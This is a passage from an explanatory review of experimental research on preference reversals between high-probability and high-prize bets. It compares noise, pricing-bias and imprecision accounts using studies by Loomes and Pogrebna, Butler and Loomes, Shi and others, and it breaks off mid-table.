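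For example, a person with *α* = 1 whose utility is the square root of the amount of money would value the P-bet at £7.68 and the $-bet at £3.13, and would choose the P-bet 68% of the time. Their prices for the P-bet can't exceed £12, but their prices for the $-bet can reach £50, and about a quarter of their $-bet prices exceed £12. They therefore price the $-bet higher 40% of the time, despite its much lower value. With independent draws, 27% of their answers would be standard reversals and 19% non-standard. Some would be strong reversals, which many other theories can't accommodate.

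Repeated choices and pricings should still reveal the true order. A bet and its certainty equivalent have the same expected utility, so the formula gives each a one-half probability of being chosen, and the certainty equivalent is therefore the median price. Anyone who usually chooses the P-bet should then have a higher median price for it than for the $-bet. This is the general result for models with stable values and no feature-based bias, including Blavatskyy's.

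### Testing the model with prices and probabilities

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, tested whether this kind of noise is enough to explain the reversals. Sixty participants each made 90 decisions, one of which counted for payment. They stated selling prices for bets with prizes of $12 and $40 at various probabilities, and chose between the bets.

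Participants also gave answers in probabilities. In this task, a participant started with some cash and stated the lowest chance of winning $12, or $40, for which they would give up the cash. A random draw set the chance on offer, and the participant traded if that chance was higher than their answer. Later they chose between two bets built from their own answers. Choosing the P-bet after matching the $-bet to the larger amount of cash was a standard reversal.

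Collins and James estimated each person's attitude to risk and level of noise from all three tasks together, then used Blavatskyy's model to predict how often reversals would occur. With money prices, standard reversals made up 45% of answers, while the model predicted 21%. With probability answers, they made up 17%, while the model predicted 23%.

The drop from 45% to 17% overstates the change, because only four of the five pairs allowed standard reversals with probability answers. On those four pairs, the rate fell from 43% to 21%. The fifth pair allowed only non-standard reversals, and more than half of participants made one.

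| Answers | Pairs of bets | Kind of reversal | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money prices | All five | Standard | 45% | 21% |
| Money prices | All five | Non-standard | 3% | 20% |
| Probabilities | Four | Standard | 21% | 29% |
| Probabilities | Fifth | Non-standard | 52% | 48% |

With money prices, the model predicts about as many reversals in each direction, but participants made almost all of theirs in one direction. Collins and James conclude that asking for an answer in money produces the extra standard reversals, and that random choice accounts for those that remain when people answer in probabilities. The second conclusion is less secure than the first, because the model predicted too many standard reversals in all four pairs even though the researchers had fitted it to the same people's answers.

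Their estimates for individuals are a more serious problem for stable values. If each person had one attitude to risk and reported it with noise, those who seemed cautious in one task should seem cautious in the others. But the correlations between tasks in estimated risk attitude ranged from −0.16 to −0.03. The noise estimates did correlate, at 0.35 to 0.64, so people who answered erratically in one task tended to do so in the others. Imprecise estimates of risk attitude can hide a real correlation, but the same data were precise enough to reveal one for noise.

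The probability task produced fewer reversals, but its answers were no more sensible. A quarter of participants priced a 0.85 chance of $12 above a 0.93 chance of the same prize. In the probability task, 38% made the equivalent mistake of demanding better odds in return for the smaller of two cash sums. Most comparisons of this kind showed more errors with probabilities than with prices. Collins and James suggest that probability answers may agree with choices because people make similar mistakes in both, so agreement between two response modes does not prove that either is accurate.

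### Estimating noise person by person

Shi tested whether any of several noise models could explain reversals when fitted to each person's repeated answers. The 175 participants in the main data set chose nine times between a 0.7 chance of ¥24 and a 0.25 chance of ¥80. They valued each bet through a series of choices between the bet and sure sums, which should make pricing more like choosing. Shi fitted Blavatskyy's model, a version in which noise grows with the range of payoffs, and the logit model, in which the odds of choosing a bet depend on the difference in expected utility. Shi assumed that each person's noise function was the same for choosing and valuing.

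Shi then simulated the experiment a million times. Reversals of both kinds made up 26% to 33% of the simulated answers, compared with 47.5% of the real ones. The models predicted about 1.5 standard reversals for every non-standard one, but participants made 9.3 for every one. Using another common utility function led to the same conclusion.

The models did even worse on data from Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, in which people stated prices directly. They predicted reversals in 22% to 28% of cases, but the actual rate was 67%. They also predicted at most about three standard reversals for every non-standard one, but the data had 122. Standard reversals alone made up about two-thirds of the answers, so the data also break both limits of the two-error model.

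One way to defend the noise account is to assume, as the two-error model does, that people are more erratic when they value bets than when they choose between them. Shi simulated this, estimating the noise in valuations from the range of sums over which participants let a computer decide for them. The simulated reversal rate rose to between 40% and 43%, close to the observed rate. The ratio of standard to non-standard reversals also rose, to about four, but this was still less than half the observed ratio.

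The models with a single noise function predicted people's choices and their valuations of the P-bet fairly well, but underestimated their valuations of the $-bet. Random error around one value should not produce a mismatch for the $-bet alone, whereas a bias towards large prizes would.

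## Experiments that locate the discrepancy

Shi's models erred mainly on the $-bet's value, but that result depends on the models' assumptions about the form of the noise. Experimenters can locate the discrepancy more directly by having people choose between each bet and a sure sum, and by repeating each question several times.

### What a sure sum reveals

An experimenter can test the prices given by the person who chooses the P-bet but prices it at £8 and the $-bet at £11. The experimenter picks a sum between the two prices, such as £9.50, and asks the person to choose between that sum and each bet. If both prices are accurate, the person will take the $-bet over £9.50 and £9.50 over the P-bet. Since they also take the P-bet over the $-bet, their choices would then form a cycle, and the prices would accurately reflect intransitive preferences.

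But if the person takes £9.50 over the $-bet, the bet is worth less than £9.50 to them, so their asking price of £11 was too high. If they take the P-bet over £9.50, that bet is worth more than £9.50 to them, so £8 was too low.

| $-bet or £9.50? | P-bet or £9.50? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | £9.50 | Intransitive choices |
| £9.50 | £9.50 | $-bet overpriced |
| $-bet | P-bet | P-bet underpriced |
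| £9.50 | P-bet | $-bet overpriced and P-bet underpriced |

"Overpriced" here means only that the price a person gives is higher than their choices imply. Loomes and Pogrebna use choices as the reference point because most decision theories start from comparisons between two options, but they take no position on which answers express true preferences.

Cycles are a serious possibility because regret theory, which economists developed in the early 1980s, predicts them. The theory holds that people give extra weight to large differences between what they get and what the other option would have paid. The $-bet's prize is £43 more than a sure £7, and the prospect of missing it makes the bet more attractive. The P-bet's prize is only £5 more than the sure £7, while winning nothing would be £7 worse, which makes the sure sum more attractive. Someone could therefore prefer the $-bet to £7, £7 to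 the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. Their prices would show a standard reversal without any bias, though regret theory cannot explain strong reversals.

In 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported that cycles in this direction outnumbered cycles in the opposite direction. But only a minority of answers were cyclical, and in 1993 Sopher and Gigliotti replied that noise could have produced the imbalance.

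### The 1990 diagnosis and its critics

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used the sure-sum method in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). Their participants priced P-bets and $-bets, chose between them, and chose between each bet and a sum set in advance. The researchers could classify a standard reversal when this sum fell between the participant's prices for the two bets. They attributed nearly two-thirds of these reversals to overpricing of the $-bet, a smaller share to underpricing of the P-bet, and no more than 10% to intransitive choices.

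They then repeated the study with delayed payments ranging from $1,525 in six months to $3,550 in ten years. Here a standard reversal means choosing a smaller, sooner payment but putting a higher immediate cash value on a larger, later one. Li and Loomes (2022) return to the original counts in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*. Participants made 296 standard reversals, and in 104 of them the fixed sum fell between the two stated values. Tversky and his colleagues attributed 57 of the 104 to overpricing of the later payment alone, 12 to underpricing of the sooner payment alone, 19 to both and 16 to intransitive choices. After similar results for risk and delay, their diagnosis became the standard view.

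The payment rule makes this result less secure. Some economists had objected to the BDM mechanism, so Tversky and his colleagues replaced it with an ordinal payoff scheme. At the end of a session with real payoffs, they drew a pair of bets at random. Each participant then had an even chance of playing the bet they had chosen from that pair or the bet they had priced higher. The scheme rewards people for putting the bets in the right order, but prices of £8 and £11 lead to the same payoff as prices of £80 and £110. Loomes and Pogrebna argue that because participants had no incentive to get the amounts right, we cannot safely conclude that they overpriced one bet or underpriced the other.

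Using the same preset sum for everybody causes a different problem, because it detects only some people's cycles. Someone whose preferences are intransitive only for sums between £6 and £7, for example, would look transitive to an experimenter who offered £9.50.

Li and Loomes add that the method discards a great deal of data, including almost two-thirds of the reversals in the study of delayed payments and just under half of those in the study of bets. It also cannot detect overpricing of the safer or sooner option, because people will take a sum above their price for the P-bet rather than the bet itself, whether they overpriced the bet or priced it correctly.

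Li and Loomes illustrate this with a person who usually chooses the sooner payment over the later one. This person's choices between each payment and cash imply that the later payment is worth £925 to them and the sooner one £875, but they state values of £1,250 and £1,150. If the fixed sum is £1,200, they take it over either payment, and the 1990 method records only that they overpriced the later payment, although they overpriced it by £325 and the sooner one by £275. Their choices are also intransitive, since they prefer the sooner payment to the later one, the later one to £900, and £900 to the sooner one. The method does not detect this because £900 lies below both stated values.

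Also in 1990, Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce adjusted the sum on offer, instead of using a fixed one, until they found where each person switched between the sum and the bet. These values contradicted people's choices less often than stated prices did, although the usual asymmetry remained for two of the four pairs of bets. The researchers suspected that participants had noticed the sums closing in on a value and started to think as if they were pricing. The asymmetry shrank further when the researchers hid the procedure by alternating its steps with unrelated questions, but that experiment had only 21 participants. The same shift in thinking may help explain why reversals remained common in Shi's data, where people also valued each bet through a series of choices.

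### Repetition and the source of errors

A single contradiction between a choice and a pair of prices can't show which answer was wrong. Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, therefore had participants choose between risky bets on three separate occasions and state selling and buying prices for them on two others. If someone takes the P-bet twice and the $-bet once, the odd answer is probably a mistake, and a statistical model can use such patterns to estimate how often people err in each task. Schmidt and Hey concluded that pricing errors caused a considerable fraction of reversals and choice errors played a minor role. They also ruled out scale compatibility as the sole explanation, which is consistent with what the earlier experiment with non-money prizes had suggested.

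A pricing error in this sense need not be random. Suppose someone chooses the P-bet all three times but asks more for the $-bet both times they price the bets. An error model has to treat either the three choices or the two prices as mistakes, and blaming the prices requires fewer mistakes. It would therefore count a steady bias in pricing as error. Schmidt and Hey's result helps to locate the problem in prices, but doesn't establish that the prices were merely noisy.

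Loomes and Pogrebna measured how much people valued bets from their choices alone. They offered each bet against a range of sure sums, four times per sum, and counted how often the person chose the bet. Someone who always chooses the bet when the sure sum is £7 or less, and never when it is £8 or more, has a choice-derived value of about £7.50. A less consistent person who chooses the bet the same number of times in total gets the same value, because slips in opposite directions cancel out.

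With these values, researchers can test transitivity without guessing the right sum in advance. They test weak stochastic transitivity, the rule that someone who takes X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, should take X over Z at least half the time. If a person's choice-derived value is £7 for the $-bet and £6 for the P-bet, they will usually take the $-bet over £6.50, and £6.50 over the P-bet. Under the rule, they should then take the $-bet over the P-bet at least half the time. If they usually take the P-bet, their choices alone produce the equivalent of a standard reversal.

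In Loomes and Pogrebna's first experiment, 101 people chose directly, eight times, between a 0.7 chance of £15 (the P-bet) and a 0.3 chance of £40. They took the P-bet in 83% of the choices. For ten people, the bet they usually chose had the lower choice-derived value, and nine of these contradictions went in the standard direction. The imbalance is unlikely to be chance, but the effect was small, since the two bets' values differed by no more than £1.50 for any of the ten.

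### The same people choosing and pricing

The second experiment added prices. Its 184 participants faced the two bets used as examples so far, a 0.8 chance of £12 and a 0.25 chance of £50. They chose between the two bets eight times, and between each bet and each whole-pound sum from £4 to £11 four times. They also stated a value for each bet four times, under the BDM mechanism.

Loomes and Pogrebna tried to make pricing as much like choosing as they could. They avoided mentioning prices, buying or selling, and mixed the pricing tasks with the choices. Participants moved a slider until they agreed with a pair of statements, for instance that they would rather play the bet than get £7.50 but would rather get £7.60 than play it. The slider always started at zero so that neither bet began with a higher number.

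| Values taken from | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals | Mean value, $-bet | Mean value, P-bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | 12 | 1 | £6.55 | £8.18 |
| Each person's median stated price | 117 | 1 | £18.32 | £8.87 |

Choice-derived values contradicted the direct choices of 13 people, or 7% of the sample, while median prices contradicted those of 118. Of the 117 people who made standard reversals, 102 chose the P-bet all eight times. Of those 102, 85 also made strong reversals. These 85 people, nearly half the sample, priced the $-bet above the most the P-bet could pay but never chose it over the P-bet.

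The gap between £6.55 and £18.32 is slightly exaggerated, because the highest sum on offer was £11. Choice-derived values could not go much above that, whereas prices could go up to £50. But participants took the $-bet over £11 only 15% of the time, so the ceiling can have affected only a minority. It also has little effect on the number of reversals, because anyone who reached the ceiling for the $-bet would usually still have a lower choice-derived value for the P-bet.

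Contrary to the 1990 diagnosis, people tended to overprice the P-bet as well as the $-bet. Two-thirds priced the P-bet above the value derived from choices, and 94% did so for the $-bet. Loomes and Pogrebna also collected prices for three other bets that different people had valued through choices, and the average price was again higher.

| Bet | Mean choice-derived value | Mean stated price | Difference |
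|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 chance of £50 | £6.55 | £18.32 | £11.77 |
| 0.3 chance of £40 | £7.22 | £15.74 | £8.52 |
| 0.8 chance of £12 | £8.18 | £8.87 | £0.69 |
| 0.7 chance of £15 | £8.64 | £9.76 | £1.12 |
| 0.8 chance of £40 | £25.12 | £29.02 | £3.90 |

These averages fit Lichtenstein and Slovic's proposal that people start from the top prize and adjust too little. For all five bets, the mean price is 73% to 82% of the way down from the top prize to the mean choice-derived value. The remaining distance, in pounds, is much larger for a bet worth £6.55 with a £50 prize than for one worth £8.18 with a £12 prize.

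A different starting point fits less well. In a 2005 example from Johnson and Busemeyer, people start halfway between a bet's two payoffs and move towards its value until they find it hard to say whether the sum or the bet is better. They would work up from £6 for the P-bet and down from £25 for the $-bet, and would tend to stop too early. They would therefore tend to overprice the $-bet but underprice the P-bet, which is the opposite of what most participants did.

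### Two consistent but unrelated patterns

If each person's choices and prices come from one set of values, the people whose choices most strongly favour the $-bet should also tend to price it furthest above the P-bet. Loomes and Pogrebna tested this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two measures rank people in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

People were very consistent when pricing bets. Those who asked more for one $-bet tended to ask more for the other (a correlation of 0.915), and the same was true of the P-bets from the two experiments (0.846). The amount by which someone priced the $-bet above the P-bet in one pair also predicted the amount in the other pair (0.889). But in the second experiment, the correlation between this difference in prices and the difference in choice-derived values was only 0.005.

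Noise in the choice-derived values can't easily explain this, because those values agreed well with the direct choices. Of the 127 people who chose the P-bet all eight times, 107 had a higher choice-derived value for the P-bet, and of the 17 who always chose the $-bet, 15 had a higher choice-derived value for the $-bet. Prices separated the two groups much less clearly. All 17 people who always chose the $-bet priced it higher, but so did 102 of the 127 who always chose the P-bet.

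The formula for correlations between response modes gives a rough idea of how surprising a correlation of 0.005 is. Suppose 0.889 is a fair estimate of the reliability of the price differences. If these measured the same thing as the differences in choice-derived values, the two should correlate at about 0.42, even if the choice-derived differences had a reliability of only 0.2.

A bias shared by everyone would not explain these results either. If everybody added a tenth of each top prize to their price, the difference between the two prices would rise by £3.80 for every person, and people would stay in the same order. A single latent value could fit these results only if the bias differed so much from person to person that it hid the differences in value. The bias would also have to be a lasting feature of how each person prices, since it shows up in both pairs of bets.

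The simplest version of adjustment from the top prize also fits the correlations poorly. If some people habitually adjusted less than others, those who asked a lot for the $-bet should also have asked a lot for the P-bet, but the correlation between the two prices was only 0.282. Adjustment may therefore describe the average participant but not how individuals differ.

Values derived from choices correlated weakly with prices, at 0.308 for the P-bet and 0.165 for the $-bet. Loomes and Pogrebna conclude that choosing and pricing involve rather different mental processes, each regular in its own way, but they don't model these processes. They accept that a few participants may have misunderstood the BDM mechanism but don't think this was the main cause of the discrepancy.

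The finding gives some support to both sides of the debate about construction. The high correlations within pricing show that people do not invent prices haphazardly, but those prices are poor predictors of which bet a person will choose. The constructed view can explain this if each person has one habitual way of building a price and another way of making a choice. Defenders of the measurement view must assume biases that are large, stable and different for each person, and must then explain why the value behind them is more than another name for what people choose.

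### When the choices themselves are inconsistent

The experiments with bets suggest that choices are nearly transitive and that prices depart from them. Li and Loomes found that this pattern does not hold for delayed payments. They asked people about £1,600 in eighteen months and £2,500 in five years, repeating each question four times. Participants chose between the two payments, stated the immediate cash sum they considered as good as each, and chose between each payment and each of eleven cash sums from £400 to £1,400. The payments were hypothetical, as in the 1990 study of delay.

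Among the 102 people whose answers allowed a comparison, median stated values produced 47 standard reversals and one non-standard reversal. Choice-derived values still produced 38 standard reversals and two non-standard ones. When Li and Loomes disregarded differences of £25 or less, 29 standard reversals and one non-standard reversal remained. Seventy people usually chose the sooner payment over the later one, but only 37 had a higher choice-derived value for it. Replacing prices with choices removed only about a fifth of the standard reversals for delayed payments, whereas it had removed about nine-tenths of them for bets.

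Pricing produced a further discrepancy. As with the bets, people overpriced both options relative to their choices, and overpriced the larger, later payment more. The mean stated values were £1,245 for the sooner payment and £1,500 for the later one, while the means derived from their choices were £879 and £892.

Both choice-derived means lie close to £900, the middle of the range of cash sums on offer. They could be nearly equal because people lean towards the middle of whatever range they see, regardless of their preferences. But if noise then decided which value came out higher, about half of the 20 people who usually took the later payment should have had a higher value for the sooner one, and only two did.

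How choices are laid out matters to some extent. When Li and Loomes put the eleven cash choices in an ordered list, participants took £400 over the sooner payment 45 times, compared with 106 times when the same choices came separately. The lists gave almost the same average values as the separate choices because the differences at the two ends of the range roughly cancelled out. They produced 40 standard reversals against two.

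Intransitive choices also make it harder to use choices as the standard for judging prices. If someone chooses the sooner payment over the later one, but also chooses the later payment over a cash sum that they prefer to the sooner one, their choices support ranking either payment first. Li and Loomes point out that the choices also imply very high interest rates. For the sooner payment, £1,600 in eighteen months, choices imply a value of £879 now and a rate of 49% a year, while the stated value of £1,245 implies 18%. For the later payment, the rates are 23% from choices and 11% from stated values. The rates from stated values are closer to those in ordinary economic life, so people may be undervaluing delayed payments when they choose rather than overpricing them when they state a value.

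### What averaging rules out

If people's values were stable and the noise in their answers was unbiased, each person's median prices should agree with their usual choice. For 118 of the 184 people in the second experiment with bets, they did not. Four prices per bet give only a rough median, and prices for the $-bet varied about five times as much as prices for the P-bet. But 117 of the 118 contradictions went in the same direction, which errors in a rough median would not produce unless they strongly favoured the $-bet.

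The person used earlier to illustrate Blavatskyy's model shows how much repeating the tasks adds. This person takes the P-bet 68% of the time and prices the $-bet above £12 about a quarter of the time. The median of four prices can exceed £12 only if at least two of them do, which happens at most 26% of the time. If each answer is independent, the chance that the median exceeds £12 and the person also takes the P-bet all eight times is about 1%. In the experiment, 46% of people did both. Reducing the noise would make this person's choices more consistent, but it would also make prices above £12 rarer.

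Averaging can't distinguish a fixed bias from a price that someone constructs the same way each time, because both remain in the average. It also doesn't remove variation that falls mostly on one side of a person's value. Someone who thinks the $-bet is worth about £6 can underprice it only slightly but can overprice it by up to £44. If they are unsure what the bet is worth and the pricing question draws them towards the upper part of the range they find plausible, all four of their prices may be well above the sum at which they would switch between the money and the bet.

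## People's reports of uncertainty about their own values

Someone may know that they prefer £30 to a 0.25 chance of £50, and prefer that bet to £2, but be unable to say whether £9 is better or worse than the bet. The sums they can't rank against the bet form an imprecision interval. On the imprecision view, this interval exists before the question is asked, much as exact values do on the measurement view, but the response mode influences which sum in the interval the person names.

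### Room for high answers

In an unpublished 1986 paper, MacCrimmon and Smith argued that imprecision could explain why standard reversals are so much more common than non-standard ones. As Loomes and Pogrebna summarise the argument, nobody should price a bet below zero or above the most it can pay. People who are unsure what a bet is worth can therefore go up to £12 for a 0.8 chance of £12, but up to £50 for a 0.25 chance of £50 (the $-bet). The $-bet leaves much more room for high prices but no more room for low ones.

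Suppose a person's interval runs from £6 to £9 for the P-bet and from £5 to £17 for the $-bet. If they pick a price at random from each interval, they will price the $-bet higher 79% of the time. If they also choose each bet half the time, about 40% of their answers will be standard reversals and about 10% will be non-standard reversals. Some will be strong reversals, because 42% of their prices for the $-bet exceed £12.

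This result requires the interval for the $-bet to extend further upwards than downwards, which is plausible when the bet is worth only a few pounds and its top prize is £50. If the interval were only wider, running from £4 to £11, the two bets' intervals would have the same midpoint, and each bet would get the higher price half the time.

The same reasoning predicts the opposite pattern when people answer in probabilities. Suppose an experimenter asks what chance of winning £100 would be as good as each bet. A 0.25 chance of £100 is better than the $-bet's 0.25 chance of £50, so the answer for the $-bet should be below 0.25. The answer for the P-bet could be anything up to 0.8. Because answers can now go higher for the P-bet than for the $-bet, non-standard reversals should become more common than standard ones.

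Some independent evidence suggests that people who are unsure of a value take cues from the range of options around it. In *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, Butler and Loomes describe an experiment in which people ranked the same two bets and the same sure sums alongside either better or worse bets. The rankings implied values for the two bets that were about 50% higher when the other bets were worse, although exact and stable values should not depend on the other bets.

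### Measuring the intervals

In *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Butler and Loomes (2007) tested both of MacCrimmon and Smith's predictions. Their 89 participants, students and staff at the University of Western Australia, considered a P-bet with a 0.7 chance of winning 24 Australian dollars and a $-bet with a 0.25 chance of winning 80.

*Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk* (Butler, Isoni and Loomes, 2012) describes how the earlier experiment measured the intervals. One procedure began with a choice between the bet and one dollar, then raised the sum a dollar at a time. At each step, participants said whether they definitely or probably preferred the bet, or probably or definitely preferred the money. A participant's interval ran from the sum at which they stopped definitely preferring the bet to the sum at which they began definitely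 preferring the money. For probability answers, participants instead compared the bet with a rising chance of winning a fixed prize larger than the $-bet's.

The pattern of reversals flipped, as predicted. The table shows the rates that Shi, Qiu and colleagues calculated in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals* (2024). They also repeated the experiment in China, with the same numbers in yuan. When a participant valued both bets equally, the rates count the $-bet as valued higher.

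| Experiment | Answers in | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Loomes | Money | 57.3% | 1.1% |
| Butler and Loomes | Probabilities | 4.5% | 20.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | Money | 42.9% | 4.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Probabilities | 9.1% | 20.0% |

The widths of the intervals also reversed, with the $-bet's wider in money and the P-bet's wider in probabilities. In money, the typical interval for the $-bet began 15% to 20% of the way up the range of sums on offer and ended just over 40% up. For the P-bet, it began between a third and a half of the way up and ended at 60% to 80%. If each range started at zero and ended at the top prize, the $-bet's interval ran from roughly $12–16 to $32 and the P-bet's from $8–12 to $14–19. The intervals therefore overlapped, but the $-bet's extended much higher, as MacCrimmon and Smith's argument requires.

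Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reducing preference reversals* that scale compatibility can also explain the flip. Answering in money would draw extra attention to the prize, which favours the $-bet, while answering in probabilities would draw extra attention to the odds, which favours the P-bet. Collins and James likewise found fewer standard reversals when people answered in probabilities, which fits either explanation.

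Participants also had no financial reason to report their intervals accurately. Someone with an exact value could have reported a small interval around it because the experimenter seemed to want one. Butler and Loomes reply that they know of no way to reward people for distinguishing a definite preference from a probable one, but that participants' answers varied sensibly with the bets.

Butler and colleagues looked for the same pattern in choices that did count for payment. They had 138 students choose three times between each bet and each of four sure sums, and between each bet and each of four chances of winning £60. As the sure sum rose, people abandoned the P-bet more abruptly than the $-bet, which suggests less noise around the P-bet's value. As the chance of £60 rose, they abandoned the $-bet more abruptly. The difference between the two bets shifted in this direction for 101 of the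 138 participants and in the opposite direction for 19. The amount of noise in someone's judgement of a bet therefore depends on what they compare it with.

This does not mean that the question creates the uncertainty. Butler and colleagues show that people whose attitude to risk varies from one decision to the next would produce the same pattern. Take someone whose attitude ranges from neutral, where only the average payoff matters, to cautious, where utility is the square root of the sum won:

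| Attitude to risk | Sure sum as good as the P-bet | Sure sum as good as the $-bet | Chance of £100 as good as the P-bet | Chance of £100 as good as the $-bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | £9.60 | £12.50 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| Cautious | £7.68 | £3.13 | 0.277 | 0.177 |

This person's range is wider for the $-bet when measured in money (£9.37 against £1.92), but wider for the P-bet when measured in probabilities (0.181 against 0.052). The same uncertainty about how much risk to accept can therefore make either bet look vaguer, depending on the scale. This uncertainty explains the reversals themselves less well, since Braga's calculations suggest that realistic variation in attitudes to risk produces only a small excess of standard reversals.

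### Whether less certain people reverse more

If imprecision causes reversals, people with less precise preferences should reverse their preferences more often. Pinto-Prades and colleagues tested this with 250 Spanish students and hypothetical treatments for a fatal illness. The P-bet treatment offered a high chance of survival in poor health, and the $-bet treatment offered a low chance of survival in better health. Students chose between the treatments and also valued each one by choosing between it and varying chances of full health. They did both tasks three times, and the researchers treated inconsistent choices as a sign of imprecise preferences.

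For the first pair of treatments, 27% of the students who had varied their choice made reversals overall, compared with 9% of those who had chosen the same treatment every time. For the second pair, the figures were 37% and 18%. This association is weaker evidence for imprecise values than it looks, because people who find two options nearly equal will both vary their choices and easily contradict them, even if their values are exact and they make only small random errors.

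The asymmetry also persisted among students whose choices never varied. Their reversals went 16 to 1 in the direction expected for probability answers in the first pair, and 34 to 0 in the second. The same difficulty arises with money answers in Loomes and Pogrebna's study, where most participants who made standard reversals had chosen the P-bet every time. People who can't tell which of two bets they prefer are unlikely to choose so consistently. For imprecision to explain these reversals, people would have to be sure which bet was better but unsure what either was worth. That is possible, but their prices should then have ranked the bets in the same order as their choices.

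Pinto-Prades and colleagues also compared five ways of asking the valuation questions. Three made it fairly obvious that the questions belonged together, while two scattered them among questions about other treatments. In the final round, the three obvious methods produced 54 reversals in the expected direction and one in the other, while the two hidden methods produced 15 in the expected direction and 6 in the other. Hiding the sequence does not change which answers are sensible, so MacCrimmon and Smith's argument does not explain why it would matter. The researchers favour the explanation that people weigh attributes differently when trying to make two options equal than when picking the better one.

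Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) studied these intervals with 33 bets and 79 participants at the University of Nottingham. For each bet, participants filled in a table of guaranteed sums that rose in steps of 50p. They marked where they were sure they preferred the bet, where they were sure they preferred the money, and where they were unsure. They then drew a line where they would switch from the bet to the money. A randomly selected row of one table determined their payment, so they had a financial reason to place the line carefully but none to report the interval accurately.

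On average, 87% of participants reported some uncertainty about a bet. When the researchers varied the distance between a bet's best and worst payoffs from £4 to £24, the average interval stayed between 25% and 27% of that distance. Intervals were narrower for bets that were close to certain to win or lose. When participants valued 14 of the bets again after other tasks, the average width changed by only about half of one percent. The bets with the widest intervals also had the prices that varied most between the two valuations. These patterns make it unlikely that people reported doubt merely to please the experimenter.

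Cubitt and colleagues then tested whether the intervals explained well-known violations of expected utility theory. One is the common ratio effect, in which people switch from a safer bet to a riskier one when the experimenter cuts both chances of winning by the same factor. When the chances were cut this way, the share of participants who priced the safer bet higher fell from 79% to 31%. In most of the comparisons, people with wider intervals were no more likely to switch. For another violation, concerning mixtures of bets, the only reliable association was between wider intervals and fewer violations, the opposite of what the explanation would predict.

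These results count against Butler and Loomes's proposal that imprecision accounts for a broad range of anomalies. They had based it on average answers, which can't show whether the people who were less sure were the ones who violated the theory. Imprecision may still explain preference reversals, which Cubitt and colleagues did not test because they inferred every ranking from prices and had no direct choices to compare them with.

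### Letting a computer decide

People sometimes vary their choices on purpose. In a 2017 experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, participants knew that they would face the same choice three times in a row, and 71% still gave different answers. Shi and colleagues used this willingness to randomise to measure imprecision with money at stake. Their 175 participants compared each bet with a range of sure sums. Each time, they could pay ¥0.10 to choose between the bet and the sum themselves, or let a computer pick for free. People should therefore pay only when they have a clear preference. The fee also discourages them from picking at random themselves.

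Letting the computer decide costs, on average, half the difference in value between the two options, so paying the ¥0.10 fee to avoid this is worthwhile whenever the difference exceeds ¥0.20. A person with an exact value should therefore let the computer decide only within a range about ¥0.40 wide. The average range was ¥1.35 for the P-bet and ¥4.74 for the $-bet. With probability answers, the P-bet had the wider range (0.06 against 0.04). These findings support the unpaid reports in Butler and Loomes's experiment, although the widths of the paid and unpaid ranges correlated only at about 0.3 for money answers.

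About 78% of participants used the computer at least once, and 65% did so at least twice in one of the four tasks. Vague values don't explain all of this use, since people who cared less about being in control tended to randomise over wider ranges, and some participants may have disliked paying the fee.

The ranges explained reversals poorly. If imprecision alone caused the reversals, a person's value for a bet should lie within the range over which they randomise. But of the 84 people with such a range for the $-bet, 36 valued the bet above it in the ordinary valuation task, and eight valued the bet below it. The ordinary task used a series of choices to narrow in on a value, so an early slip could have produced some of these discrepancies. For the P-bet, only 10 of 47 people gave a value outside their range.

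People whose ranges for the two bets don't overlap should also choose consistently between them, yet 60 of 119 such people varied their choices. Standard reversals were somewhat more common among people whose ranges did overlap (50.0% against 39.5%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues then simulated the experiment on the assumption that the same imprecision governed choosing and valuing. Reversals of both kinds made up only 10% to 25% of the simulated answers, with at most 1.7 standard reversals for every non-standard one. The simulation therefore underestimated both the rate and the asymmetry, as Shi's noise models did. The simulated results again came closer to the real ones only when the researchers estimated choices and valuations separately, which means accepting that the response mode matters in a way that a shared range does not explain.

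### Vague values and poor readings of sharp ones

An interval shows that a person is unsure, but not why. Cubitt and colleagues compare doubts about a preference with doubts about a fact. A person who knew little about French politics might have said in December 2014 that they weren't sure whether François Hollande was president of France, although there was a definite answer. Similarly, someone might have an exact value for a bet but be unsure what it is, or they might have no exact value.

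In *Preference Cloud Theory*, Bayrak and Hey trace the imprecision to people's vague understanding of numerical probabilities. They assume that people value bets using a rule that builds on Leonid Hurwicz's criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Suppose a person who cares only about average winnings understands the P-bet's 0.8 chance of winning as somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, and the $-bet's 0.25 chance as between 0.15 and 0.35. The P-bet is then worth between £8.40 and £10.80 to them, and the $-bet between £7.50 and £17.50. If they consider only the worst case, they prefer the P-bet. If they weight the two cases equally, they value the P-bet at £9.60 and the $-bet at £12.50, so they prefer the $-bet.

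A person who used the same weights for every task would still have one value for each bet, so their choices and prices would agree. To produce the reversal in this example, a person must be more cautious when choosing than when pricing. Vague probabilities make a reversal possible, but the response mode must also affect the weights people use.

Other researchers assume that preferences are precise and that people struggle to work out what those preferences imply. Shubatt and Yang (2026), in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, report that Enke and Graeber (2023) measured cognitive uncertainty, people's doubt about whether their own valuations are right. People who were less sure gave valuations closer to the middle of the scale, both when stating a value and when working through a list of choices. If uncertainty pulls answers towards the middle, averaging them will not remove the resulting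 error.

Shubatt and Yang tested this kind of noise on 252 people with four pairs of bets. Both bets in a pair had the same average payoff, but one had a larger prize and a smaller chance of winning. In one pair, for instance, the riskier bet was a 2% chance of $30 and the safer one a 20% chance of $3. In another, they were an 18% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $27. Participants valued the bets in four ways, and each way led the majority to a different set of rankings:

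| What participants adjusted to match the bet | Two pairs with very different prizes | Two pairs with similar prizes |
|---|---|---|
| A prize won with a 20% chance | Riskier bet higher | Safer bet higher |
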